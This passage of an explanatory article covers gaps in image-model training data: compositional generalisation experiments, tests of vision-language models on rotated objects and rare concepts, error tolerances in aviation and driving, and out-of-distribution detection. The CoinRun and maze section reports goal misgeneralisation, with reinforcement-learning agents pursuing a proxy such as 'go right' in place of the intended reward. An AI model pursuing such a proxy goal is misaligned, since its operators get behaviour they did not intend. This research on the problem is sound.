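| Abstract shapes, 14 × 14 | 93% | 60,000 | 80.1% | 66.0% |
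| Abstract shapes, 14 × 14 | 93% | 120,000 | not given | 57.3% |

Doubling the number of digit-colour pairs in training, without adding pictures, reduced ResNet-50's error on the withheld pairs from 34% to 5%. The error on abstract shapes was still 20%, even though each shape lacked only one of the other attribute's 14 values.

Uselis and colleagues describe three phases that occur as the share of pairs in training rises. They also trained a new final layer on pictures of all the pairs, to separate what a network's features contain from how its final layer uses them.

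When the training data included up to about 10% of the pairs, accuracy on missing pairs was no better than chance, and even the new final layer's accuracy was below 80%. On a ten-by-ten grid, 10% means each digit appears in only one colour, so poor features are to be expected.

Between about 25% and 75%, the new final layer could recover both attributes perfectly, while the original networks reached only 60% to 80% accuracy on missing pairs. The features contained the information, but the original final layer had learned to extract it in a way that worked only for familiar pairs. Above 75%, the features became close to additive, and accuracy on missing pairs passed 90% in most of the collections.

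On a ten-by-ten grid, 20% of the pairs can be enough if a network already has an additive representation. These networks needed nearly four times that share because they also had to learn the representation. The number of values per attribute matters too. Accuracy on missing pairs rose when Uselis and colleagues added values to each attribute while keeping the number of pairs per value the same, even though this lowers the share of pairs seen in training.

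During training, Uselis and colleagues saved several versions of each network and kept the one that did best on the missing pairs, so the figures are favourable to the networks. They did this to measure what the networks were capable of, but a developer who lacks those pairs can't choose the best version this way.

They also had each network predict both attributes from shared features, which they considered another advantage. Madan and colleagues' results suggest that this was a disadvantage, and that two separate networks might have needed fewer pairs.

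### A coin at the end of the level

A missing combination can also affect where a system goes. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward. The training set had 100,000 different levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

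Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Going to the coin and going to the right had earned the same reward during training, and the agent had learned to go to the right. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from cases where an agent stops acting competently in a new situation.

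The agent's coin collection rate can be misleading, because the coin may lie in its path. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected a randomly placed coin in 59% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, so most of the pickups were probably accidental.

The coin had always been next to a wall in the training levels, so the agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the character pass through the wall. The agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 trials. However, the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned a different rule from the part that chose actions, and neither rule was about the coin.

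Moving the coin to a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and moving it in a larger share helped more. The digit networks needed much more variety, but the coin test was easier. The 2% of levels had coins in the same kinds of places as the test, so the combinations were rare in training rather than missing. The other 98% of levels rewarded both rules equally, so following a rule that led to the coin did not reduce the agent's reward there.

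*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) tests missing positions more strictly. In its version of the experiment, training coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level. The agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, including the four fifths where it had never seen one. Apparently the coin's position only had to vary enough that the agent could not succeed just by going to the end.

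Slightly varying an attribute during training doesn't always stop a network from relying on it. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a piece of cheese, which they placed within a region at the upper right corner. As they enlarged the region, the agent got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but the agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, although its training was consistent with either colour or shape being the goal.

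### Why variety helps and volume does not

In several of these experiments, the researchers also changed the number of training pictures. Madan and colleagues chose the size of each main training set by adding pictures until accuracy on missing pairs stopped improving, which happened at 3,400 pictures for the rendered cars. Covering more pairs with the same number of pictures still improved accuracy. Cooper and colleagues got similar results with half as many pictures of their aeroplanes.

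Uselis and colleagues used up to four times as many pictures, but accuracy on missing pairs remained 60% to 80% below accuracy on familiar ones. Their test made this almost inevitable because it used three values of each attribute but only three pairs, so each colour, for instance, appeared with only one digit. A network that always answers with a pair it has seen can get at most one of the two attributes right in a new pair, which alone lowers accuracy by at least 50 points. Adding more pictures of the same three pairs could not have helped the network learn which attribute was which.

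Their experiments on MPI3D, the robot-arm photographs, are a fairer test because the training set covered six of the nine pairs, which can be enough in principle. More pictures still brought no benefit. With the abstract shapes, the vision transformer's accuracy fell from 66.0% to 57.3% when the number of pictures was doubled. The fall may be an accident of training, but it gives no sign that more pictures help.

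A network can learn a wrong rule that still gives the right label for every pair of attributes it has seen in training. Once it labels those familiar pairs almost perfectly, another thousand pictures of them produce hardly any errors for training to correct. A picture of a new pair can expose the rule. If a network has learned to identify a digit partly by its colour, a single digit in an unexpected colour produces an error, and training adjusts the weights that caused it. More pictures of familiar pairs still help when the network has too few to learn those pairs. Madan and colleagues had only 1,700 training pictures of everyday objects for 24 or more pairs, and accuracy on missing pairs stayed low however many pairs the training set covered.

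Variety can therefore substitute for full coverage under two conditions. Each value must appear with enough different partners that neither attribute predicts the other, which in the digit experiments required most of the grid rather than the theoretical minimum. The features that identify an object must also remain recognisable in the missing combination. This is plausible for a digit in a new colour or an aeroplane rotated within the picture. It did not hold for aeroplanes turned in depth, even when the training set showed 40 of the 50 aeroplanes from every direction. Anyone collecting training data for such views would still need pictures of the particular object.

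## Tests of large pretrained models on rare views, colours and combinations

The networks in the preceding experiments mostly learned from collections that researchers had built for those experiments. Large image models now start with pretraining, in which they learn from hundreds of millions or billions of pictures, mostly gathered from the web. A collection that large includes many odd angles, unusual colours and unlikely pairings, so it might fill the gaps that made smaller networks fail. Researchers can rarely afford to retrain such a model with one value withheld, so they test finished models on pictures that are probably rare on the web, or count what a public collection contains and compare the counts with a model's accuracy.

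### Before web-scale training

Concern about narrow image collections predates current networks. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to tell which of 12 well-known collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. With only cropped pictures of cars from five collections, it was right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. One collection favoured side views, and another had many racing cars.

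They also trained a car classifier on each of six picture collections and tested each classifier on all six. The score was average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with cars above pictures without them. The average score was 53.4% on the collection used for training and 27.5% on the others. The score of the classifier trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9% to 26.7%, while that of the one trained on PASCAL VOC, which had more varied views of cars, fell only from 35.2% to 32.6%.

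Neural networks replaced these classifiers but had trouble with unusual views too. In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues found that two widely used networks misclassified objects in most of the unusual poses they tested. The same year, another group released ObjectNet, a test set of household objects photographed at odd angles and in odd places. CLIP, a model that learned to match 400 million web images with their captions, later did well on it. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) presents evidence that a large and varied training set is not enough, though it first mentions CLIP's result as a sign that it might be.

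Abbas and Deny (2023), in *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, tested 38 networks on rendered pictures of 17 objects. Turning an object more than 10 degrees from upright lowered accuracy by an average of 29.5 points, with a range of 14.5 to 45.5 points across networks. Networks trained on more pictures generally lost less accuracy. A version of Noisy Student EfficientNet, trained on 300 million pictures, lost the least. Networks trained on 3.6 billion pictures did no better, possibly because Noisy Student's training had included rotated and distorted copies.

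When Abbas and Deny turned objects around three axes and also changed their size, the loss grew to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks, they could predict accuracy on these images by multiplying the network's accuracy on turned objects by its accuracy on resized ones. For example, a network that correctly classifies 80% of turned objects and 90% of resized ones should correctly classify about 72% of objects that are both. By that rule, a model that is modestly weak on each of several attributes will do badly on pictures that are unusual in all of them.

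The 38 networks did much better on real footage than on rendered pictures. On frames from videos that people made by walking around everyday objects, they lost only 5.2 points on average compared with ordinary photographs, and four of those trained on very large collections lost almost nothing. People rarely film objects from below or upside down, so the footage contained fewer extreme views than the rendered pictures.

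### Naming objects in unusual poses

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and models the same test. They rendered 51 objects without backgrounds, each upright and in 180 random rotations. They used only objects that a version of EfficientNet recognised when upright. For each object, they picked one rotated view that EfficientNet named correctly and one that it got wrong, except for six objects that it recognised in every rotation, which had one rotated view each. This gave 147 pictures, 96 of them rotated.

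Twenty-four people took the test twice, choosing between two names for each picture, one correct and one wrong. The wrong name was EfficientNet's incorrect answer or, if EfficientNet had been right, usually its second-ranked answer. The first time, each picture appeared for 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by flickering coloured noise. The second time, people could look for as long as they liked, and took two seconds on average.

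| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| SWAG, the best pure-vision network | 100% | 70.1% |
| Average of five pure-vision networks | 99.6% | 67.1% |
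| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so 67.1% is a weak score. Claude 3 Opus could fall below 50% because the wrong name was one a network had rated as plausible, and because any answer other than the two names counted as an error. The pure-vision networks were right on at least 91% of the same kind of pictures when the objects were within 10 degrees of upright, so the pictures' artificial look doesn't explain the drop.

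Choosing the pictures with EfficientNet made the test harder for networks than for people. The five pure-vision networks averaged 80.0% on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet classified correctly and 54.2% on those it got wrong, while people did about equally well on both. Nearly half of the rotated pictures were EfficientNet failures, but Ollikka and colleagues put its failure rate on random poses at 14.5%. Weighting the two groups by that rate raises the networks' average to about 76%. The selection bias therefore accounts for some, but less than half, of the gap between networks and people.

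The timed trials suggest that people recognise strange poses differently from familiar ones. Seeing an object for only 150 milliseconds was enough when it was upright, but lowered people's scores by about ten points when it was rotated. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain needs time for signals to pass back and forth between its regions, whereas the pure-vision networks process each picture in a fixed number of steps. At 40 milliseconds, people scored about as badly as those networks but made different mistakes. For instance, all five networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, apparently because of its thin legs, while most people identified it correctly.

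Gemini 1.5, a large model, came close to human accuracy on this task by 2024. The test can't show how it did so, because Google has not published the model's training data, which may have included many rendered objects in unusual poses.

### Judging how far an object has turned

Newer models still do poorly when asked how far an object has turned. *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 vision-language models, including GPT-5.4, on photographs of 73 products on a turntable. The models saw two views of a product and judged whether it had turned at all, which they got right 87.8% of the time on average. They averaged only 37.9% when asked whether the turn was less than, equal to or more than 90 degrees. Guessing gives 33.3% on that question, and people scored 93.3%. GPT-5.4 scored 97.9% on the first question and 40.3% on the second.

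When three of the models had to pick an exact angle, at least 91.8% of their answers were 0, 90 or 180 degrees, although the test used nine angles. They still favoured these three angles when Wang and colleagues removed the pictures. Apart from recognising that an object had not moved, the models were mostly repeating the angles most common in text.

The models had learned more about rotation than their answers suggested. Wang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the internal activations of each of the three models, and it classified turns as small, medium or large much more accurately than the model did in its answers. When the researchers extracted such information from three models and gave it back to the models as text, average accuracy over the benchmark's eight tasks rose by 7.9 to 12.6 points.

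One possible cause is that captions rarely mention how far an object has turned. A model might then see thousands of turned chairs with no words describing the turn, like the brick sorter that has no training picture labelled "yellow". *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) gives this idea some support. It reports that two CLIP models generally did better on groups of attributes that their training captions mention often, and much worse on several groups that the captions seldom mention. The comparison shows only a broad pattern, since some attributes may be harder to see.

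Training on suitable labels helps. In *Toward Comprehensive 3D Grounding*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may locate a chair without identifying which way it faces. Existing models sometimes predict the direction from an object's usual pose, which fails when the pose is unusual. The researchers fine-tuned a model on about 718,000 examples with labelled orientations and added outputs designed for the task. The resulting model did substantially better than other vision-language models.

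Another skill is predicting a view without seeing it. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tests this separately, by showing a model a picture and asking what would be visible or readable after half a turn. In a similar task with solid objects, Wang and colleagues specified a rotation and asked which of several views would result. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 37.5% of the time and people 87.2%. A model that is good at naming turned objects can therefore still be unsuitable for a robot that has to work out how to grasp them.

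### Camera angles missing from the examples

Other tests give a model a few reference views and ask it to handle a new one. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) did this with seven pretrained image models, without further training. They stored the models' features for labelled photographs of objects taken at certain camera angles, then used the closest matches among those features to outline objects photographed at other angles. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the total area they cover together.

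| Model | References at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees | References at 0 and 90 degrees | Reference at 0 degrees only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.790 | 0.773 |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.734 | 0.701 |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.592 | 0.506 |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.462 |

DINOv3's score fell by about two hundredths of a point when the space between reference views widened from 30 degrees to 90, while TIPS lost about a third of its score when only the front view was left as a reference. All the models had the same references, so the difference must come from how they were built and pretrained. Lilova and colleagues suggest that DINOv3 benefits from training that rewards similar features for altered versions of the same picture. Every model's accuracy fell fastest over the first small changes of angle and then more slowly.

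These angles were missing only from the reference pictures. The pretraining data probably included many side views of sofas and microwaves, so the test measures how well the models connect one view with another. It provides little evidence about how they handle views missing from pretraining.

A change of camera also affects models that reason in text. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressLM*, showed vision-language models a demonstration of a robot's task and a single later picture, and asked what percentage of the task was complete. Of the 13 existing models compared, 12 made larger errors when the picture came from a different camera than the demonstration. GPT-5's error score rose from 14.6 to 20.5, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B's rose from 21.4 to 45.7. GPT-5 still ordered the stages of a task equally well from either camera, so it could still interpret the scene.

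### Counting coloured blocks

The test closest to the toy-brick sorter uses program-generated objects made of 10 to 15 coloured cubes. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), models saw each object from two opposite sides and had to report how many cubes of each colour it contained. The best of 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got every count right for 7.2% of the objects. Of 30 volunteers given one object each, 28 (93.3%) got every count right.

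An answer was marked correct only if the count for every colour was right, which makes low scores likely. Twelve of the models got about 32.5% of the individual counts right for colours that were present. At that rate, if errors were independent, a model would get every count right for an object with just four colours about 1% of the time. But the individual counts were also poor. Averaged over the whole palette, those models' errors were larger than if they had always given each colour's average count.

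Further tests on one model, Qwen3.5-27B, separate colour from shape. It was right on 3.0% of the solid objects but on 52.4% when the same cubes appeared as flat, separate tiles. In most of its remaining errors on the tiles, it confused gold and yellow. Counting those two as one colour raised its accuracy to 89.8% on tiles but only to 6.0% on solid objects. Its difficulty was therefore mainly with the solid arrangement, and its trouble with colour was largely with the boundaries between colour names.

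Fine-tuning on 800 similar objects raised the score on solid objects from 3.0% to 68.6%. It left the image-processing part of the model unchanged, so that part must already have supplied much of the necessary information. As with rotation, pretraining had given the model useful visual features but hadn't taught it to use them to answer this kind of question.

### What web collections contain

Researchers can check this more directly when the training data is public. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) searched the captions and images of five public training datasets to count how often 4,029 concepts, such as goldfish or brushing teeth, appeared. They then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models.

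Each tenfold increase in the number of training examples of a concept improved performance by roughly the same amount. If that amount were 10 percentage points, a model that was 50% accurate on a concept with 1,000 pictures would need a million pictures to reach 80%.

More than two thirds of the concepts appeared at almost negligible rates compared with the size of the collections. Collecting data from a different part of the web doesn't help much, because the same concepts tend to be rare there too. Concept frequencies in any two of the four collections compared had a correlation of at least 0.63.

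Udandarao and colleagues then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The 40 CLIP models they tried were up to 20 percentage points less accurate on it than on ImageNet. Some of that loss may have nothing to do with frequency, since small brown snakes, for example, are hard to tell apart. The gap was narrower for more capable models, which gained about 1.6 points on the rare concepts for each point they gained on ImageNet.

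Combinations are even sparser. Uselis and colleagues charted which adjectives appear with which nouns in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million images. Most possible pairs never occur, and even plausible ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" are rare or absent. But a pair missing from the captions is not always a gap in coverage. Few systems will ever need to recognise "electric cheese", which is also in their example grid, and a photograph can show a tiny seat without a caption that calls it tiny.

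### Familiar objects in new pairings

Two studies of CLIP have conflicting results on how much it matters when pairs are missing from the training data. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used standard captioned photographs whose objects had each appeared in a model's training data, but never all together. The model succeeded if its first ten choices included the right picture for a caption, or the right caption for a picture. It did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones when searching for pictures, and slightly worse when searching for captions.

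CLIP's success on a combination of objects depended on how common each object was in its training data. Wiedemer and colleagues predicted it from the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies. For an object with a million training pictures and another with 100, this mean is 10,000, so one rare object lowers it sharply. They conclude that CLIP learns objects independently and can recombine them, and that developers should concentrate on the rare objects.

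Qu and Xie measured how often two words appear in the same caption, relative to chance. If each word is in 1% of captions, both would appear together in 0.01% by chance, so a pair found together in 0.1% is ten times as common as expected. They then generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an ImageNet object with something else, and asked a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to name the object. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the rarest 5% of pairs by this measure than for the most common 5%. With a much larger model, the difference fell only from 14.8 points to 13.4.

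The image generator may have drawn strange pairs less clearly, but that probably doesn't explain the whole effect. In a second test, Qu and Xie pasted small pictures of other objects onto real photographs, and accuracy was still 10 points lower for the rarest pairs. LLaVA, a model built on CLIP, also tended to answer "yes" to questions about things that often occur together, whatever the picture showed.

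The two results are compatible if CLIP recognises each object fairly independently but also uses the objects around it as a clue. Ranking the right caption in the top ten is a lenient test, which CLIP may pass by recognising one distinctive object. Choosing one name out of 1,000 is stricter, so a small bias towards the wrong name is more likely to cause an error. Wiedemer and colleagues also counted an object only when it was both in the caption and detected in the image, so some of their new combinations may have appeared in training pictures whose captions left out one of the objects. A combination of five objects also counted as new even if four of them often appear together.

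Uselis and colleagues tested four pretrained models, including CLIP and DINOv2, on attributes such as colour and shape. They treated the models' representations as additive and used two combinations per value to classify the rest. In every dataset, the best model was over 90% accurate on at least one attribute. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation, but no model was reliable on everything. When the researchers instead trained small classifiers on the models' features, all four models did better on missing combinations than a network trained from scratch. Like that network, though, they improved when the classifier was trained on more combinations.

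### Generalisation or coverage

The argument for scale is that training on more data has repeatedly made rare inputs less of a problem. Networks trained on hundreds of millions of pictures had the smallest losses on unusual poses, more capable models did relatively better on rare concepts, and CLIP could find photographs of objects that its training data never showed together. Supporters can also argue that pretraining doesn't have to cover everything, because a model that learns features separating colour from shape may need only a few hundred examples to adapt, as with the coloured blocks.

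One argument against relying on more pictures is that they can't cover every combination. Qu and Xie found 21,718 words that occur more than 10,000 times in the captions of LAION-400M, which makes about 236 million possible pairs and 1.7 trillion possible groups of three. A caption with ten such words contains 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so 400 million captions of that length could cover every pair many times, but at most about 3% of the groups of three. Most of these groups describe nothing anyone would photograph, but the number of sensible ones also grows much faster than any collection can. More pictures may also not help when a model already has the information but doesn't use it, as with the size of a turn.

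A good score alone can't settle the argument, because the model may have generalised to a rare view or its training data may have included that view. Udandarao and colleagues took a collection of 200 million images and removed the 50 million most similar to the test pictures. Models trained on the remaining 150 million were substantially less accurate. By the logarithmic trend, losing a quarter of the data at random should have reduced accuracy only slightly, so much of the original accuracy probably came from training pictures that closely resembled the test pictures.

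Nobody outside the companies can run that check on Gemini or GPT-5, because their training data are not public. Failures are easier to interpret than successes. When GPT-5.4 scores close to chance on a 90-degree turn, its training was evidently not enough for that task, whatever it contained. Gemini 1.5 Flash's 97.7% shows that it could name those 51 objects in those poses, but gives much less reason to expect the same accuracy on a machine part with no pictures on the web.

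## How the tolerated error decides whether generalisation is useful

Gemini 1.5 Flash's 97.7% accuracy on rotated objects would be more than enough for sorting holiday photographs. It would be too low for the brick sorter in the thought experiment, which may get only 18 bricks in a million wrong. Whether a network does well enough inside a gap in its training data depends on the tolerated error rate, how often inputs fall in the gap, and how many mistakes the network makes elsewhere.

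### The largest error a gap can have

Let g be the share of inputs in use that fall in the gap, c the error rate on the inputs that the training data covers, and h the error rate inside the gap. Then:

total error = (1 − g) × c + g × h

If the task tolerates a total error of t, the highest error rate it allows inside the gap is:

largest h = (t − (1 − g) × c) / g

Suppose yellow bricks are missing from training and make up a sixth of the bricks on the belt, and the network never errs on the other colours. A tolerance of 0.000018 then allows it to get up to about one in 9,300 yellow bricks wrong, while a tolerance of 5% allows up to 30%.

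Errors on the other colours use up part of the tolerance. If the network gets 3% of them wrong, it can get up to 15% of yellow bricks wrong and stay within a 5% tolerance. If it gets 6% of them wrong, it must get every yellow brick right, and above 6% even perfect generalisation to yellow would not make the network acceptable. If the missing colour is rare enough, the network can fail on all of it and still be acceptable. For example, if yellow bricks were 2% of the total and the network got 3% of the rest wrong, its total error would stay below 5% even if it never recognised a yellow brick.

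g depends on the inputs the network receives in use, so it can change after training. If yellow bricks went from a sixth of the belt to a third, a network with no other errors could get at most 15% of them wrong, instead of 30%, and stay within the tolerated error.

### Errors that an average hides

In the experiments with rendered bricks, VGG16 named 90% of bricks correctly in the poses it had trained on and 8% of those lying on their side. Its total error depends heavily on how common sideways bricks are:

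| Share of bricks on their side | Total error | Error on sideways bricks |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 37.3% | 92% |
| 10% | 18.2% | 92% |
| 1% | 10.8% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 92% |

The total error would be 10% without any sideways bricks. The network misnames nearly every sideways brick, but when 1% of the bricks on the belt are sideways, someone who monitors only the total error sees it rise by less than one point.

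Worst-group error, the highest error rate in any group of inputs, is 92% in every row. If a task requires each group to meet the tolerance, the error allowed inside the gap is t, however rare the gap is. With a tolerance of 5%, the sorter could then get at most 5% of yellow bricks wrong.

Which mistakes a network makes matters more when it detects people than when it sorts bricks. Rouhani and Tsotsos cite a study of pedestrian detectors by Li and colleagues, in which the proportion of children missed was around 20% higher than the proportion of adults missed. If most pedestrians in a test are adults, the detector's average score mainly reflects how well it detects adults.

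One weakness of worst-group error is that the tester has to choose the groups, so a value that nobody thought to list, such as the position of the sun, doesn't get one. Some groups are also hard for any system, such as the plates that an overhead camera can't tell from taller bricks.

Some mistakes can also do more harm than others. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, 50 of whom are ill. A network that labels everyone healthy has an error rate of only 0.5%, but it misses all 50. A second network finds 45 of them and wrongly flags 300 healthy people, for an error rate of 3.05%. The second is better if a missed illness does more than about seven times as much harm as a false alarm. If the training data contains no examples of an illness, the network will almost never report it, so nearly all its mistakes on patients with that illness will be the more harmful kind.

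### How many trials a tolerance requires

If a network's true error rate is e, the probability that it makes no mistakes in n independent trials is (1 − e)^n. This probability falls to 5% when n is about 3/e, so a tester who sees no errors in 3/e trials can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below e. A tolerance of 5% requires about 60 trials, and a tolerance of 0.000018 requires about 167,000.

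The conveyor belt carries that many bricks in under five minutes, but someone has to know the right answer for each one. The test is also hard to pass. A network whose error rate is half the tolerated rate would get through 167,000 trials without a mistake only 22% of the time. If the tester allows one mistake, the test needs about 263,000 trials.

The trials must also resemble the inputs in use, because pictures with the same gap as the training set measure only c, however many there are. Near-copies add little, since a hundred pictures of one brick count as far fewer than a hundred independent trials.

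A tester who knows about the gap can sample it directly. It takes about 27,800 yellow bricks to show that the network gets fewer than one in 9,300 of them wrong. If every colour must meet the tolerance of 0.000018 separately, the test needs 167,000 bricks of each colour, or a million in total. A random sample would need nearly 17 million bricks to include 167,000 from a group that makes up 1% of the belt.

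### Official tolerances in aviation and driving

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aircraft in the United States. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives manufacturers guidelines in which the allowed probability of a failure depends on its severity:

| Severity | Effect on passengers | Allowed probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
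| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | 1 in a billion |

Setting a separate tolerance for each kind of failure is a practical way to account for some failures being worse than others. According to *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, a European guidance document on the same subject, the last figure came from dividing an overall risk of one in ten million per hour equally among the failures that could prevent a safe landing, which implies about a hundred such failures.

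The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

Showing that a vehicle meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death, by the rule for trials without failures. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles driving ten hours a day would need 300 days, and those hours would have to include the conditions missing from the training data. Showing that a system meets the aviation limit for catastrophic failures would take three billion hours without one. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, and allows manufacturers to rely partly on a disciplined development process, in which they define the system's requirements and verify that the design meets them.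 This process is harder to apply to a neural network, because no one can write a full list of requirements for recognising a pedestrian.

Recent accuracies fall far short of the strictest of these figures. The best accuracy for unfamiliar camera directions in the 2025 brick experiments was 97%, and in 2026 GPT-5.4 scored 97.9% at judging whether a product had turned at all. These error rates of 2% to 3% are more than a thousand times the brick sorter's tolerance.

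Comparing these error rates with the limits for driving and aviation takes an extra step, because those limits are set in failures per hour, not per picture. Suppose a car's network classifies ten pictures a second and gets 3% of them wrong. It makes about 1,080 errors an hour, so the car can stay within the European limit only if no more than about one error in ten billion causes a death. That may be plausible, because most errors could be harmless, and the network may classify the next picture correctly, a tenth of a second later, before the car acts on a mistake.

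A coverage gap undermines this protection because it makes errors persist. If the training data contain no pedestrians in a certain pose, the network may misclassify a person in that pose in every picture until the pose changes. Shared gaps weaken backup systems too. The FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and it tells manufacturers to consider failures with a common cause. Two networks that each err once in 1,000 inputs would both be wrong only once in a million inputs if their errors were independent. If their training data had the same gap, both could fail on most inputs in that gap.

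### Declining to answer

A system can also meet a strict tolerance by leaving some inputs to a person. In selective prediction, a network gives each input a confidence score and answers only if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among the answers, but also the share of inputs answered. (Researchers call this share "coverage", which has nothing to do with coverage gaps.)

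*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one whose confidence ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. If a network is right on a share *a* of all inputs, the ideal system could answer that share without errors. If it answers a larger share *s*, its accuracy on those inputs falls to *a* / *s*.

Selective prediction, in which a network declines the inputs it is least confident about, works only as well as its confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. When a third of the bricks lie on their side, VGG16 is right on 62.7% of all bricks. With ideal confidence scores, it could answer for 66% of the bricks and keep its error rate on those to a tolerated 5%. If the scores were unrelated to whether its answers were right, its error rate would stay at 37% however many bricks it declined.

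Rabanser and Papernot tried to improve the ranking on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling, a common correction that makes a network's confidence match its accuracy more closely, barely changed the distance from the ideal because it hardly alters which pictures rank highest. Combining five separately trained networks helped most.

When Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on photographs that were increasingly corrupted, and so less like the training data, the ranking got worse and the results fell further below the ideal. The same happened with cancer-detection images from a different hospital system. Rabanser and Papernot describe classifiers in these conditions as "over-confidently wrong". The confidence score is therefore least reliable on the inputs where declining to answer matters most.

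*ShiftGuard* (2026) describes an algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv that uses a sample of labelled inputs to choose the threshold so that the error rate among answered inputs has a guaranteed upper bound. The bound holds for inputs from the same source as the sample. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that a related guarantee needs the data to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. That condition fails if the sample has no yellow bricks but the belt that follows includes them.

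Theory is more encouraging if the system can see some unlabelled inputs from the gap. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites PQ learning, a framework from 2020 in which a system can deal with inputs that differ arbitrarily from its training data by abstaining. For example, unlabelled rear views of cars can help a network learn which pictures to decline, though they can't teach it which car model each picture shows.

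The European Union's regulation similarly requires an automated vehicle to recognise the limits of the conditions its manufacturer designed it for, including rain, snow, fog, light and time of day. When it reaches one of those limits, it must warn any operator and slow to a stop in the safest possible place. This works for conditions that the manufacturer has listed and the vehicle can measure. For a pedestrian in an unfamiliar pose, the network itself would have to detect that something was unfamiliar.

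### Whether networks recognise unfamiliar inputs

*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested ImageNet-trained networks on two kinds of picture that have no ImageNet class: microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian art form with geometric and floral patterns. The networks assigned each kind to many unrelated labels, and their internal activity varied much more from picture to picture than it did within a familiar class. Someone with a batch of such pictures would notice the disorder, but a sorter that has to decide about one picture at a time has only one label to go on, and that label may look quite ordinary.

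Other methods score single pictures. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 40 of them in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. In one test, they trained networks on photographs without ink marks to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, then checked whether each method could pick out photographs with ink on the skin. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one, which is 50% for guessing.

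Detection depended on the colour of the ink. One widely used method, the Mahalanobis score, had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black. For ink in colours unlike the lesions (green, purple and black), none of the 40 methods reached an AUROC of 75%, even with its best settings, so each rated a familiar picture as stranger than an inked one at least a quarter of the time.

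This result is surprising because black ink looks less like anything in the training pictures. Anthony and colleagues trace it partly to how some methods measure how unusual a picture is. The Mahalanobis score compares a picture's internal features with those of the training pictures, and gives less weight to features that varied a lot in training. Features that respond to colour tended to vary a lot, so even a large change of colour adds little to the score. Removing the features most sensitive to the ink's colour narrowed the difference for several methods.

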